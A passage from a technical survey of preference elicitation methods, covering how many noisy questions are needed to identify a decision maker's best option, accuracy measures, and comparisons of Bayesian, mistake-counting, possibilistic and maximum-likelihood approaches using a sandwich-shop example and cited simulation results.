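The first route solves an easier problem exactly, but the strongest rival it finds may not make the most valuable question, as the ham against cheese example showed for error-free answers. The second route has the better objective but may stop at a local optimum.

The first route also depends heavily on the solver. Bourdache and colleagues say it can handle an ordered weighted average, but only with many extra variables and constraints. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) calls the approach computationally demanding and notes that solvers often don't support non-linear utility. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) avoids calling a solver between questions by preparing a pool of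 candidates in advance. However, it fits the weights by maximum likelihood instead of keeping a distribution over them.

Each method could also be used on the other kind of problem. The growing set of challengers would work for a catalogue if a scan of the list replaced each solver call. The work per round would then grow with the number of options rather than the number of pairs. Gradient ascent could search for an imaginary pair of knapsacks, because a knapsack with five criteria is a point with five coordinates. Replacing the imaginary pair with real knapsacks would take two ordinary knapsack calculations, one for each possible answer, using the average weights after that answer.

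## How many questions buy how much accuracy?

A computer can scan a million options in a few seconds, but most people will answer only one or two dozen questions. Information theory limits how much a procedure can learn from those answers, however well it chooses the questions.

### The smallest possible number

A yes-or-no answer has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, and part of that is noise. If the decision maker errs at a constant rate e, the noise accounts for

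h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

so her answer can carry at most 1 − h(e) bits about her preferences. This is 1 bit if she is always right, 0.53 bits if she errs 10% of the time and 0.28 bits if she errs 20% of the time.

Identifying one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, or about 6.6 bits for 100 options. The user therefore has to answer at least 7 questions if she never errs, 13 if she errs 10% of the time, and 24 if she errs 20% of the time.

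In the sandwich shop, the probabilities of being best are 0.5 for cheese, 0.3 for duck and 0.2 for ham, so the uncertainty is 1.49 bits. Without errors, the shortest interview took 1.5 questions on average, almost exactly the minimum of 1.49. With a 20% error rate, the minimum rises to 5.3 questions.

These figures assume that errors are independent and that every question divides the remaining probability evenly. A short list of options rarely allows such even splits, so actual interviews tend to be longer. With noisy answers, the result is also never completely certain. If we accept a 5% chance of ending with the wrong option, the minimum for 100 options and a 20% error rate falls from 24 questions to 22. Nowak's guarantee for the same case needed at least 150 questions, and a good procedure needs somewhere between 22 and 150.

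A good prior reduces the number of questions needed by making some options more likely than others at the start. Accepting a near-best option also reduces it. The table gives the minimum number for three cases with 100 options. In the second, ten options share 90% of the prior probability. In the third, each option would be an acceptable substitute for four others.

| Error rate | Most bits per answer | Equally likely options | Ten likely favourites | Near-best is enough |
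|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 24 | 15 | 16 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 56 | 35 | 37 |

The prior helps only people whose tastes it predicts. Someone whose favourite is one of the other 90 options will usually need a longer interview than if the procedure had started with equal probabilities.

An average error rate can also make answers look less informative than they are. Suppose she never errs on half the questions and errs 40% of the time on the other half. Her average error rate is 20%, but her answers can carry 0.51 bits on average, compared with 0.28 if she erred 20% of the time on every question. Probit and logistic errors are uneven in this way because they occur mostly when the options are nearly tied.

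### Three measures of accuracy

A study can report whether the procedure found the best option, how much utility its recommendation loses, or how far the estimated weights are from the true ones. The sandwich shop shows how much these measures can disagree:

| True t | Estimated t | Error in t | Recommended | Best | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.18 | Duck | Duck | 0 |
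| 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.02 | Ham | Duck | 0.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Cheese | Duck | 3.6 |

The second estimate of t is much more accurate than the first, but it leads to choosing the wrong sandwich. That mistake hardly matters, because ham and duck are almost equally good for someone with t = 0.71.

The person who has to live with the choice cares most about how much utility it loses compared with the best option. Many studies instead report the recommendation's rank, which is harder to interpret. The tenth-best of 100 similar options may be almost as good as the best, while the second-best of four very different options may be much worse than the best.

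The choice of measure also affects which questions are worth asking. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek compared three ways of choosing questions in simulations where the unknowns were the priorities of the options themselves, not the weights of criteria. With 15 options and medium-sized errors, random questions identified the best option after 30 comparisons in 61.4% of runs. A rule designed to estimate all 15 priorities accurately did no better, at 60.6%, and used questions on options that had little chance of winning. Their own rule, which keeps comparing the current leader with its closest untested rival, identified the best option in 68.2% of runs.

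### Results for lists of 100 options

One set of tests ran the polyhedra method, which keeps a single probability for each option, on 40 random problems with 100 options and five criteria. In each problem, every option was best under some weights. The simulated decision makers made Gaussian errors, while the method assumed a constant error rate of 20%.

With a weighted sum, the average rank of the recommendation fell below 2 after about 14 questions when at most 10% of the answers were wrong, but it was markedly worse when 22% were wrong. With an ordered weighted average, the average rank fell below 2 even when 25% were wrong, so an error rate above 20% doesn't always make the recommendations poor.

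That last result is plausible because the Gaussian errors were mostly in near-ties, so the answers to easier questions were much more reliable than average. Some options were also more likely than others to be best at the start. With a constant error rate of 25% and all options equally likely at the start, 14 answers would provide at most 2.6 bits, leaving as much uncertainty as a choice among 16 equally likely options.

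*Incremental Elicitation of Rank-Dependent Aggregation Functions based on Bayesian Linear Regression* reports tests on 50 problems of the same size, with the true weights drawn at random. The procedure's own estimate of the minimax expected regret fell below 3% of its initial value within about a dozen questions, and the recommendations hardly improved after that.

| Aggregation function | Wrong answers at σ = 0.1 | Wrong answers at σ = 0.2 | Average rank of the recommendation |
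|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered weighted average | 19% | 26% | 5 or better, but about 6.5 at σ = 0.2 |
| Choquet integral | 10% | 17% | 5 or better |

In the hardest case, where 26% of answers were wrong, the procedure recommended the best option in half of the problems, while a robust method did so in 36%. The procedure's recommendations had an average rank of about 6.5, so those that weren't the best option must have ranked about 12th on average.

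More wrong answers made the real rank worse but had little effect on the estimated regret. An interview with many wrong answers could therefore look almost as conclusive as one with none, and a stopping rule based on estimated regret would end both at about the same time. The prior may be partly responsible because it makes the procedure treat the first answers as more reliable than they are.

The polyhedra method achieved better ranks although it stores much less information. However, the two sets of tests generated their options differently, so the results don't show that it is the better method. The polyhedra method also assumed an error rate of 20%, which may have prevented overconfidence.

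### Larger catalogues and more criteria

Guo and Sanner measured the loss in utility directly. They averaged it over 20 simulated interviews of up to 20 questions for each of three catalogues: 20 artificial items, 120 computers with 8 attributes, and 506 houses in Boston with 14 attributes. Their simulated users followed a different response model from the one used for updating, but almost never made a serious mistake.

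The method they recommend estimates the expected value of information for every question that includes the current best item. It was among the fastest at reducing the loss on all three catalogues. But when they drew the users' utilities for the houses from normal distributions, the loss after 20 questions was still above 0.1 on their normalised scale.

In principle, nine error-free answers could identify one of 506 equally likely houses. The procedure needed many more because a comparison of two real houses seldom splits the possibilities evenly. Its updates also ignore correlations between the utilities of different attributes, so they lose some of the information in each answer.

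Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo (2025), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization*, tested their method on design problems with three, six and nine objectives (criteria), including a car cabin. They modeled utility with a Gaussian process instead of assuming a formula for it. Each question compared the two designs that would make the best shortlist of two.

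Each interview in Huber and colleagues' study began with 12 to 30 random comparisons and continued with 50 chosen ones, for a total of 62 to 80. They describe the number of questions as small, but answering that many would be demanding for a person. The number of random comparisons depended on the number of design variables, even though the best version of the method models preferences over the objectives.

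One version of the method first computed a large list of Pareto-optimal designs and then asked about designs on the list. It improved quickly but often stopped improving early, because the list didn't contain designs close enough to the ideal one. The other version searched for new designs throughout the interview and kept improving. It did better on every problem except the one with three objectives, where a list could cover the possibilities well.

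The simulated answers in these main tests contained no errors. In separate tests, the simulated decision maker erred in about 15% or 30% of comparisons between designs in the top 1%. Regret still fell, but more slowly. These error rates aren't directly comparable with those in the 100-option tests, because the decision maker would err much less often when comparing ordinary designs.

Huber and colleagues also let the procedure end with a menu of 4 or 16 designs instead of a single recommendation. Larger menus generally reduced regret, especially after few questions or noisy answers. However, the regret calculation assumed that the user would always pick the best design on the menu. Choosing from 16 designs is a difficult question whose answer can carry up to 4 bits of information, and someone who errs in 15% of close comparisons is unlikely to answer it perfectly.

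### Fast gains, then a long tail

In most of these simulations, the loss falls steeply at first and then levels off, after roughly 12 to 15 questions for 100 options and five criteria. It levels off even sooner in the knapsack problems, but later when there are many unknown weights or no formula for utility.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek give figures for the flat part of the curve. With 15 options there are 105 possible comparisons. The table shows how often their rule had found the best option after 30 and 45 comparisons, and how often all 105 answers identified it. σ is the typical error in the logarithm of a stated ratio.

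| σ | 30 comparisons | 45 comparisons | All 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 82.1% | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| 0.30 | 68.2% | 75.2% | 76.1% |
| 0.50 | 56.0% | 65.2% | 67.5% |

With the largest errors, comparisons 31 to 45 raised the success rate by 9 percentage points, while the next 60 added about 2. Even after every possible question had been asked, almost a third of the runs failed to identify the best option.

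Despite these failure rates, the loss of utility was small. With the same errors and a stopping rule that used 42 comparisons on average, the recommended option was only 3.6% worse than the best, averaged over all runs. In most failures, the recommended option must therefore have been nearly as good as the best.

Near-ties explain why the tail is so long. Suppose two sandwiches are still in contention, and we want the majority of her answers to be right with 95% probability. If her errors are logistic with s = 0.91 and independent even when we repeat the question, the number of repetitions depends on the gap between the sandwiches:

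| Utility gap | Chance of a wrong answer | Questions needed | Loss if the choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 3 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 34% | about 25 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 47% | about 900 | 0.1 |

For small gaps, halving the gap about quadruples the number of questions required but halves the possible loss. Tossing a coin to choose between the last pair would lose 0.05 points on average, which is too little to justify answering 900 questions.

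This also explains why the three measures improve at different speeds. Utility lost falls fastest because large gaps are easiest to detect. Finding the best option can take much longer if another option is nearly as good.

The error in the weights usually takes the longest to shrink. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, prove a limit for the related problem of estimating how likely people are to choose each of several products. If no product's probability is close to zero, the average squared error cannot ultimately fall faster than in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Halving the typical error then takes at least four times as many questions. A study that needs precise weights, for example to predict choices among future products, therefore requires a much longer interview than one that needs only a single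 recommendation.

### Some questions are more work than others

Choices between nearly equal options are harder than obvious ones and tend to take people longer, so the number of questions doesn't fully measure the effort of answering them. These close choices become more common as the interview goes on because the procedure has already eliminated the clearly inferior options, so the last questions are often the most tiring and the least useful.

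Users also have to wait for each question. With a Choquet integral, the 2019 procedure takes 35 seconds per question, or 7 minutes for a dozen questions. Guo and Sanner cut the wait on their smallest catalogue from 10.4 seconds to 1 by considering only questions that include the current best item. They lost very little, because after the second question the unrestricted search always chose such a question anyway.

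Other kinds of question can provide more information but take longer. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) reports measured times relative to a simple comparison:

| Question | Relative time |
|---|---|
| Compare two options | 1 |
| Set a required and a desired level with sliders | 3 |
| Rank all the options shown | 4 |
| Choose some of the options and rank them | 5 |

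Ranking only some of the options took longer than ranking all of them, probably because people first had to decide which ones to include. The sliders took three times as long as a comparison, though the researchers had expected them to take only twice as long.

A ranking of four options has 24 possible orders, so it can provide up to 4.6 bits of information. If ranking takes four times as long as a pairwise comparison, it provides at most 1.15 bits in the time one comparison takes, compared with 1 bit from an error-free comparison. This advantage is small and would disappear if people made more mistakes when ranking.

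*Beyond Labels* (2026) proposes choosing the question with the most expected bits per unit of response time or mental effort. In that study, larger sets of items always gave more information, so a procedure that only minimized the number of questions would show people as many items as possible. Dividing by time or effort can favor smaller sets.

### Putting a price on each type of question

*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) applies the same principle to choosing between comparisons and indifference adjustments. In an indifference adjustment, the decision maker changes one score until two options are equally good. We could ask our sandwich eater how much tastier the cheese sandwich would have to be to match ham. With t = 0.9, cheese is worth 5.4 and ham 7, so she should say 1.6/0.9 = 1.78 points. An exact answer of 1.78 reveals that t is 0.9, whereas "I prefer ham to cheese" only shows that t is above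 0.5. In practice, her answer would be less precise. If she said 1.3, we would estimate t as 0.74 but still recommend duck.

Burnat counts a comparison as 1 unit of effort and an adjustment as 1.15 units, because 83 roofing professionals in a study by Haidinger and colleagues needed about 15% more time and effort for adjustments. An adjustment is then worth asking for if it provides at least 15% more information than a comparison. The procedure can also evaluate a new design, which counts as 5 units and represents an expensive simulation or experiment.

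In simulations with a budget of 500 units, the procedure used mostly comparisons on easy test problems and more adjustments on hard ones. The table gives the final regret on the two hardest problems, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Problem | No preference questions | Comparisons only | Adjustments only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WFG4 | 2.43 ± 0.12 | 2.24 ± 0.13 | 2.24 ± 0.13 | 2.14 ± 0.15 |
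| WFG9 | 3.77 ± 0.91 | 3.90 ± 1.5 | 3.90 ± 1.5 | 2.82 ± 1.4 |

Burnat reports a 25% improvement on WFG9, but with only five runs and such large variation, it could easily be due to chance. Comparisons and adjustments gave identical results, and on WFG9 neither did better than asking nothing. This suggests that most of the remaining regret came from failing to find good designs, not from misunderstanding the decision maker, so we can learn little from the test about the value of either type of question.

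Another flaw is that the procedure measures the benefit of a question in bits and the benefit of a new design in points of utility, then divides each by its cost and compares the results. Multiplying every utility by ten would make new designs look ten times as valuable compared with questions, even though the underlying preferences would be the same. Measuring both benefits by the expected value of information would avoid this.

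### Questions that go unanswered

People may also skip a question, which then gives no information. Fukuda and Inoue therefore multiply a question's information gain by the probability of a reply. They studied surveys of a population, where each question shows some of seven products and asks which one the respondent would choose. A question showing all seven could give up to 2.8 bits, but if only 30% of people reply, the expected gain is at most 0.84 bits. A question showing two products could give up to 1 bit if everyone answers.

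The procedure uses the replies so far to learn the reply rate for each number of products. The table shows the squared error in the estimated choice probabilities after 100 questions.

| How questions were chosen | Squared error |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.0130 |
| Information gain | 0.0152 |
| Information gain × chance of a reply, full search | 0.0119 |
| Information gain × chance of a reply, quick search | 0.0117 |

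Choosing questions by information gain alone did worse than choosing them at random because it ignored the risk of getting no reply. Weighting information gain by the chance of a reply reduced the error by about 9% compared with random questions. The quick search did slightly better than the full search even though it can't find better questions, so chance accounts for part of these differences.

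The same weighting could work in an interview with one person, but the model would have to change. Fukuda and Inoue assume that the chance of a reply depends only on the number of products shown, and infer nothing about preferences from a refusal. But an individual may refuse because the options are nearly tied or the choice involves a painful conflict. Discarding such refusals can distort the estimated weights, as it did in Flanigan and Si's simulations.

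### Fatigue

Burnat models fatigue by treating each adjustment as more burdensome than the last. In the test with the strongest fatigue, the procedure asked 70 preference questions instead of the 159 it asked without fatigue, and regret rose from 0 to 0.14. The size of this effect is uncertain because the test without fatigue doesn't match the main experiment on the same problem. Adjustments made up 62% of the 159 preference questions in that test but 20% of the 36 in the main experiment, so the set-ups must have differed in some important way.

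Tired people may also make more mistakes, which Burnat acknowledges but doesn't simulate. This could limit accuracy however long the interview lasts. Suppose the decision maker's error rate starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point with each question. Her first 20 answers can carry at most 6.1 bits and the next 20 less than 1 bit in total. After that, she is answering at random. Even if every question were perfectly chosen, her answers would carry at most 6.9 bits, slightly more than the 6.6 needed to identify one of 100 equally likely options.

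## Do methods without Bayesian updating cope with errors as well?

Noise and fatigue limit what any procedure can learn from a person's answers. A procedure can tolerate mistakes without Bayes' rule by keeping some weights that contradict a few answers. Researchers who prefer non-Bayesian methods raise four objections to the Bayesian approach: it needs a prior, it is slow, its guarantees hold only on average, and it can hide that no weights fit the answers.

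### How serious are the objections?

One objection to using a prior is that it contains information even when we have none. Destercke (2026), in *Uncertainty in preference modelling*, gives an example with six candidate values for one weight: 0.1, 0.25, 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. If all six are equally likely, the weight has a 1 in 2 chance of being above 0.55. Adding 0.5 as a seventh candidate lowers this to 3 in 7, although we have learned nothing about the decision maker. The objection is correct, but a difference of this size disappears after an answer or two, and only an overconfident prior does lasting harm.

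The objection that Bayesian methods are too slow is partly out of date. Teso, Passerini and Viappiani (2016) found in *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning* that three Bayesian methods quickly became impractical as the number of options grew. Since then, Vendrov and colleagues have chosen questions from a million options in under a second, and Bourdache and colleagues have chosen them for knapsack problems in about 4 seconds.

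A posterior can give the probability of a large loss as well as the expected loss, which indicates little about the worst case. Before any questions, ham has an expected loss of 0.95 and a 10% chance of losing the decision maker more than 2 points. A cautious buyer could set a limit on that chance.

Adam and Destercke raise the fourth objection. Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of each answer, so the posterior always adds up to 1, even if every possible weight fits the answers badly. However, that total measures how well the model fits the answer, and a procedure can record it before dividing. Multiplying the totals gives the probability of all the answers under one aggregation function, which we can compare with their probability under another.

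The person who judges a sandwich mainly by its strongest point truthfully ranks the four duck, cheese, fish, ham. If she answers all six questions once, and we assume a 20% error rate and uniform priors, her answers have a probability of 0.005 under the weighted sum and 0.05 under the ordered weighted average. This is evidence of about 10 to 1 for the ordered weighted average, which is the right formula. If she answers every question twice, the ratio rises to about 170 to 1.

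Unlike this comparison, a predictive check doesn't require a second formula. The analyst compares the answers the fitted model would produce with the real ones. If this person answers all six questions five times, the best-fitting weighted sum contradicts all ten of her answers about cheese against ham and cheese against fish. With independent errors at a rate of 20%, the chance of ten wrong answers out of ten is about 1 in 10 million. Something must be wrong with the model, but the check doesn't show whether the problem is the formula or a misread menu. Both remedies also depend on asking questions that expose the problem, and the current solution strategy may never ask them.

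### Counting mistakes

*Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simple alternative. The procedure draws a few thousand weight vectors at random before the interview. For each vector, it then counts how many of the decision maker's answers would be mistakes if those were her true weights. A vector is plausible if its count is within κ of the lowest, with κ = 2 in the paper. The procedure stops when the same option is best under every plausible vector.

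It chooses each question as follows:

1. Take the vectors with the lowest count. If they disagree about the best option, compare the two options that are best for the most vectors.
2. If they all agree on one option, allow one extra mistake. Compare the agreed option with the rival that is best for the most vectors in this larger group.
3. If there is still no rival, allow two extra mistakes.

A slower version considers every pair of options that the relevant group still supports and picks the pair that splits the group most evenly. In steps 2 and 3, it considers only pairs that include the agreed option.

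Suppose the sample in the sandwich shop example consists of ten flavour weights, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Cheese is best for five of them, ham for two and duck for three. The decision maker's true t is 0.9, and she gets the first question wrong. The table shows the number of mistakes for each vector after each answer.

| Question | Answer | 0.05 to 0.45 (cheese) | 0.55 (ham) | 0.65 (ham) | 0.75 to 0.95 (duck) |
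|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese or duck | "Cheese" (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese or ham | "Ham" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese or ham | "Ham" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ham or duck | "Duck" | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ham or duck | "Duck" | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Ham or duck | "Duck" | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Ham or duck | "Duck" | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

After seven questions, every vector that favours another sandwich has at least three more mistakes than the duck vectors, so the procedure recommends duck.

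### Why counting is almost Bayesian

Under the constant-error model, a weight vector that contradicts m of n answers gives those answers a probability of

δ^(n − m) × (1 − δ)^m = δ^n × ((1 − δ)/δ)^m

The factor δ^n is the same for every vector, so the likelihood depends only on the number of mistakes. If all the sampled vectors start with equal probability, the vectors with the fewest mistakes are exactly those with the highest posterior probability. With a 10% error rate, each extra mistake divides a vector's probability by 9.

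We can therefore turn the last row of the table into a posterior. With a 20% error rate, duck has a probability of 99.2%. With a 40% error rate, its probability would be only 72%, yet mistake counting would stop at the same point because it doesn't use an error rate. This is convenient when the rate is unknown, but the same κ then provides less certainty when answers are noisier.

The two approaches also differ in how they treat the number of vectors that favour an option. At a 10% error rate, a vector with three more mistakes than the leader is 729 times less probable. If 729 such vectors favoured one option and only the leader favoured another, a Bayesian procedure would consider the two options equally likely to be best, but mistake counting would ignore the 729 vectors. Mistake counting does use the number of vectors to choose questions, so the way the sample is drawn acts partly like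 a prior.

### The comparison with 1,000 options

Escamocher and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 options, each best under some weights. They simulated 100 decision makers who erred 10% of the time, and drew 4,000 weight vectors. They compared both versions with minimax regret using the current solution strategy, and with a Bayesian method from Viappiani and Boutilier that stopped when the expected loss fell below 0.001. Each cell gives the average number of questions, the share of interviews that ended with the best option, and the seconds per question.

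| Criteria | Minimax regret | Bayesian | Counting, fast version | Counting, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 / 60% / 4.1 | 12 / 97% / 2.6 | 11 / 100% / 0.04 | 12 / 100% / 0.3 |
| 4 | 8 / 34% / 3.4 | 18 / 99% / 3.7 | 22 / 100% / 0.04 | 18 / 99% / 0.5 |
| 5 | 12 / 34% / 3.7 | 26 / 97% / 5.1 | 30 / 97% / 0.04 | 26 / 100% / 2.6 |
| 6 | 17 / 28% / 3.7 | 36 / 100% / 5.5 | 36 / 100% / 0.04 | 28 / 100% / 4.8 |

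Minimax regret was right about as often as it would be if it needed every answer to be correct. It was right 34% of the time, and the chance of getting through 12 questions without a mistake is 28%.

The other three methods were about equally accurate, since differences of 1 to 3 interviews in 100 could easily be chance. With five criteria, the fast version of mistake counting asked four more questions than the Bayesian method but took less than a hundredth of the time. It was faster partly because it used 4,000 weight vectors, while the Bayesian method used 50,000. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from its quick way of choosing questions, since the even-split version spent 2.5 of its 2.6 seconds choosing them. A Bayesian procedure could use the same 4,000 vectors, counts and questions, and would be nearly as fast.

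The fast version also has to find the best option for every sampled vector in advance, once per catalogue. This took 8 seconds for 2,000 vectors and 40 seconds for 10,000. Using more vectors made the interview longer, from 27 questions with 2,000 vectors to 35 with 10,000. The number of options had little effect on its length. With four criteria, going from 200 options to 1,000 added between one and two questions.

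The test was easier than its 1,000 options might suggest. With a 10% error rate, identifying one of 1,000 equally likely options takes at least 19 questions, but 11 were enough when there were three criteria, so some options must have been much more likely than others. Escamocher and colleagues report only how often each method found the best option, not how much utility it lost when it didn't. This puts the Bayesian method at a disadvantage, because its stopping rule accepts a near-best option.

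### Higher error rates and what the theorems guarantee

With four criteria and 10,000 vectors, the fast version found the best option in all 100 interviews at every error rate up to 15%. Its accuracy fell to 94% when 20% of answers were wrong and to 88% when 25% were. The drop comes from the stopping rule, because three extra mistakes correspond to odds of 729 to 1 at a 10% error rate but only 64 to 1 at 20% and 27 to 1 at 25%. Raising κ would restore the accuracy but make the interview longer.

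Escamocher and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong recommendation approaches zero as κ grows, and that for any κ the procedure stops eventually with probability 1. If the decision maker never errs, it always finds the best option, provided that at least one sampled vector gives the same answer as her true weights to every possible question. Escamocher and colleagues call this a strong assumption. The proofs for noisy answers need it too, along with two other conditions:

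- The errors are independent, with a probability that may vary but never exceeds some ρ below one half.
- If the interview never ended, every question would recur without limit. The tested versions don't ensure this, but occasionally running through all the questions would.

The argument compares the true weights with one false vector. On questions where the two disagree, a right answer counts as a mistake for the false vector, and a wrong answer counts as one for the true weights. After K such questions with error rate ρ, the false vector has K(1 − 2ρ) more mistakes than the true weights on average, with a standard deviation of 2√(Kρ(1 − ρ)). For K = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the average difference is 8 and the standard deviation is 1.9, so the false vector is very unlikely to remain within two mistakes of the true weights.

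The bound in the proof is too loose for practical use. With 4,000 vectors and a 10% error rate, it requires κ = 39 to keep the chance of a wrong recommendation below 5%. Treating the lead as a random walk gives a tighter bound. The chance that a particular false vector ever has κ + 1 fewer mistakes than the true weights is at most 1/9^(κ+1), so κ = 5 is enough for all 4,000 vectors together.

Varying error rates don't invalidate the proof, but they make mistake counting less efficient. Under the logistic model with s = 0.91, a contradicted answer about duck and cheese, with a gap of 3.6, should divide a vector's probability by 52, while one about fish and ham, with a gap of 0.6, should divide it by only 1.9. Mistake counting treats the two alike. The experiments didn't test this weakness because the simulated decision makers erred at a constant rate.

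### A fixed allowance for mistakes

Other researchers set a hard limit on the number of mistakes. Wei, Liu and Xu attribute one such technique to Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026). *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) gives the details. Each answer has a variable that must be 0 or 1. If it is 0, the weights must agree with the answer, and if it is 1, they must agree with the opposite answer. An integer-programming solver can then search all possible weights, not just a sample. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) similarly allows a fixed share of the answers to be wrong.

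The number of mistakes allowed has to be generous. If the decision maker errs 10% of the time and the procedure allows 2 mistakes in 20 answers, there is a 32% chance that she makes more than 2 and the procedure rules out her true weights. Allowing 4 mistakes reduces that chance to 4%, but leaves many more weights possible. Mistake counting adapts better because it compares the count for each set of weights with the lowest count.

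### Degrees of certainty

Adam and Destercke extend the robust approach with possibility theory. Either the decision maker or the analyst can give each answer a degree of certainty α between 0 and 1. Weights that agree with the answer get a possibility of 1, and weights that contradict it get 1 − α. If α is 1, the method is the same as the robust approach, and if α is 0, the answer has no effect.

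The procedure can combine two answers by taking the smaller of the two possibilities, multiplying them, or using the Łukasiewicz rule, which adds them, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with 0. Suppose our decision maker with t = 0.9 mistakenly says that she prefers fish to duck, with a certainty of 0.7. She then correctly says that she prefers duck to ham, with a certainty of 0.9.

| Value of t | "Fish" alone | "Duck" alone | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
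|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.667 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.667 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Above 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The true value is now among the most plausible, although no value of t has a possibility of 1. The inconsistency measure is 1 minus the highest possibility, here 0.7. Bayesian updating would rescale the numbers and lose this sign of inconsistency unless the procedure recorded it separately.

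When every answer has the same α, the product rule is another way of counting mistakes. A weight vector that contradicts m answers has a possibility of (1 − α)^m, so the inconsistency depends only on the smallest m among the vectors. With α = 0.7, the inconsistency is 0.7 when that smallest m is 1 and 0.91 when it is 2. The minimum rule discards more information. It treats contradicting ten answers as no worse than contradicting one, so all vectors tie once each of them contradicts at least one answer.

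To make a recommendation, the procedure averages worst-case regrets at different levels of possibility. Suppose her only answer was the mistaken "ham rather than duck", with a certainty of 0.7. The worst case for values of t up to 0.7 then has a weight of 0.7, and the worst case over the whole range has a weight of 0.3. Cheese has a regret of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.06 and ham has 2.3, so the procedure recommends cheese. The robust approach would also recommend cheese, but would guarantee a loss of at most 0.8, when she actually loses 3.6.

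Adam and Destercke say their method keeps the robust guarantees without the strong assumptions. They prove that the regret it computes is never below the robust figure and never rises while the answers are consistent. But as they acknowledge, and as the example shows, this regret no longer limits the real loss once she makes a mistake. The method does give a more cautious estimate and a warning.

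### Does the warning help?

Adam and Destercke simulated 200 interviews with 30 options and four criteria. The decision makers answered correctly 70% of the time and at random otherwise, so about 15% of their answers were wrong. Each interview ended after 15 questions, or earlier if the regret reached zero or the procedure detected an inconsistency.

| Certainty assumed | Average real loss | 95% confidence interval |
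|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.032–0.055 |
| 0.7 | 0.044 | 0.030–0.058 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.063–0.100 |
| 1 (robust) | 0.105 | 0.082–0.127 |

Assuming a certainty of 0.5 or 0.7 cut the robust approach's loss by more than half, while assuming 0.9 cut it by only about 23%. The procedure sometimes detected a contradiction by the third question, because it still considers weights that earlier answers made less possible, so the answers to its later questions can contradict the earlier ones. The experiment didn't include a Bayesian method.

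The same measure can also reveal a wrong aggregation function. When the procedure assumed a weighted sum but the decision makers used an ordered weighted average that strongly favoured the lowest score, inconsistency rose quickly. It took longer to appear when their ordered weighted averages were close to a plain average. The measure can't distinguish a wrong function from ordinary mistakes, and these decision makers' answers were inconsistent for both reasons. Destercke suggests starting with a simple family of functions and moving to a richer one when contradictions appear, but describes this as speculative.

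A method that detects a contradiction also needs a way to choose which answers to drop. Adam and Destercke (2022), in *Repair preference elicitation*, look for maximal coherent subsets, which are sets of consistent answers that would become inconsistent if any other answer were added. Listing them all is NP-hard. In 100 simulations with 20 answers each, Destercke reports an average loss of 0.233 for a naive correction and 0.046 for keeping the coherent subset with the greatest certainty. Always knowing the best subset would have reduced the loss to 0.007.

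### Fitting one set of weights

Maximum-likelihood methods search for the weights that make the answers most probable. They use the same response model as the Bayesian approach, and with a uniform prior their estimate is the peak of the posterior, but they don't average over other possible weights.

Using a single value of t instead of the whole posterior can matter after only a few answers. Suppose the decision maker says she prefers duck to cheese, and we assume a constant error rate of 20%. Every t above 0.643 then shares the highest likelihood. Choosing the middle of that range, 0.82, leads to duck, with an expected utility of 6.66, while averaging over the whole posterior leads to ham, with 7.00.

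Defresne and colleagues assume logistic errors and adjust the weights by gradient ascent. Each step moves the weights towards the score differences that favour the chosen option, in proportion to the probability of the other answer under the current weights. With s = 1, that probability is 0.12 if the current weights put the chosen option ahead by 2, and 0.88 if they put it behind by 2. An unexpected answer has more influence, but only up to a fixed maximum, so one mistake can't overwhelm the other answers.

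One method measures uncertainty without a posterior by fitting 25 weight vectors from different random starting points. Each question compares two options from a prepared pool of 10,000, chosen for high average utility and for disagreement among the 25 vectors. The two options come from different clusters. Without clustering, 98% of pairs were too similar, and regret on a routing problem with ten stops rose from 0.5% to 13.5%.

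They compared their method on a computer configuration task with Teso and colleagues' SetMargin and with Choice Perceptron, which updates the weights by the full score difference after every answer. The regrets are those after 100 questions.

| Method | Regret | Questions to reach 10% regret | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 2.2% | 50 | 4 seconds |
| SetMargin | 4.9% | 62 | 348 seconds |
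| Choice Perceptron | 6.6% | 51 | 64 seconds |

On the routing problem, maximum likelihood needed 20 questions to reach 10% regret and Choice Perceptron needed 66, which are both long interviews. The experiments didn't include a Bayesian method. In the computer task, the simulated users also made few serious mistakes, because the weights that mattered were mostly around 25 while the noise had a scale of 1.

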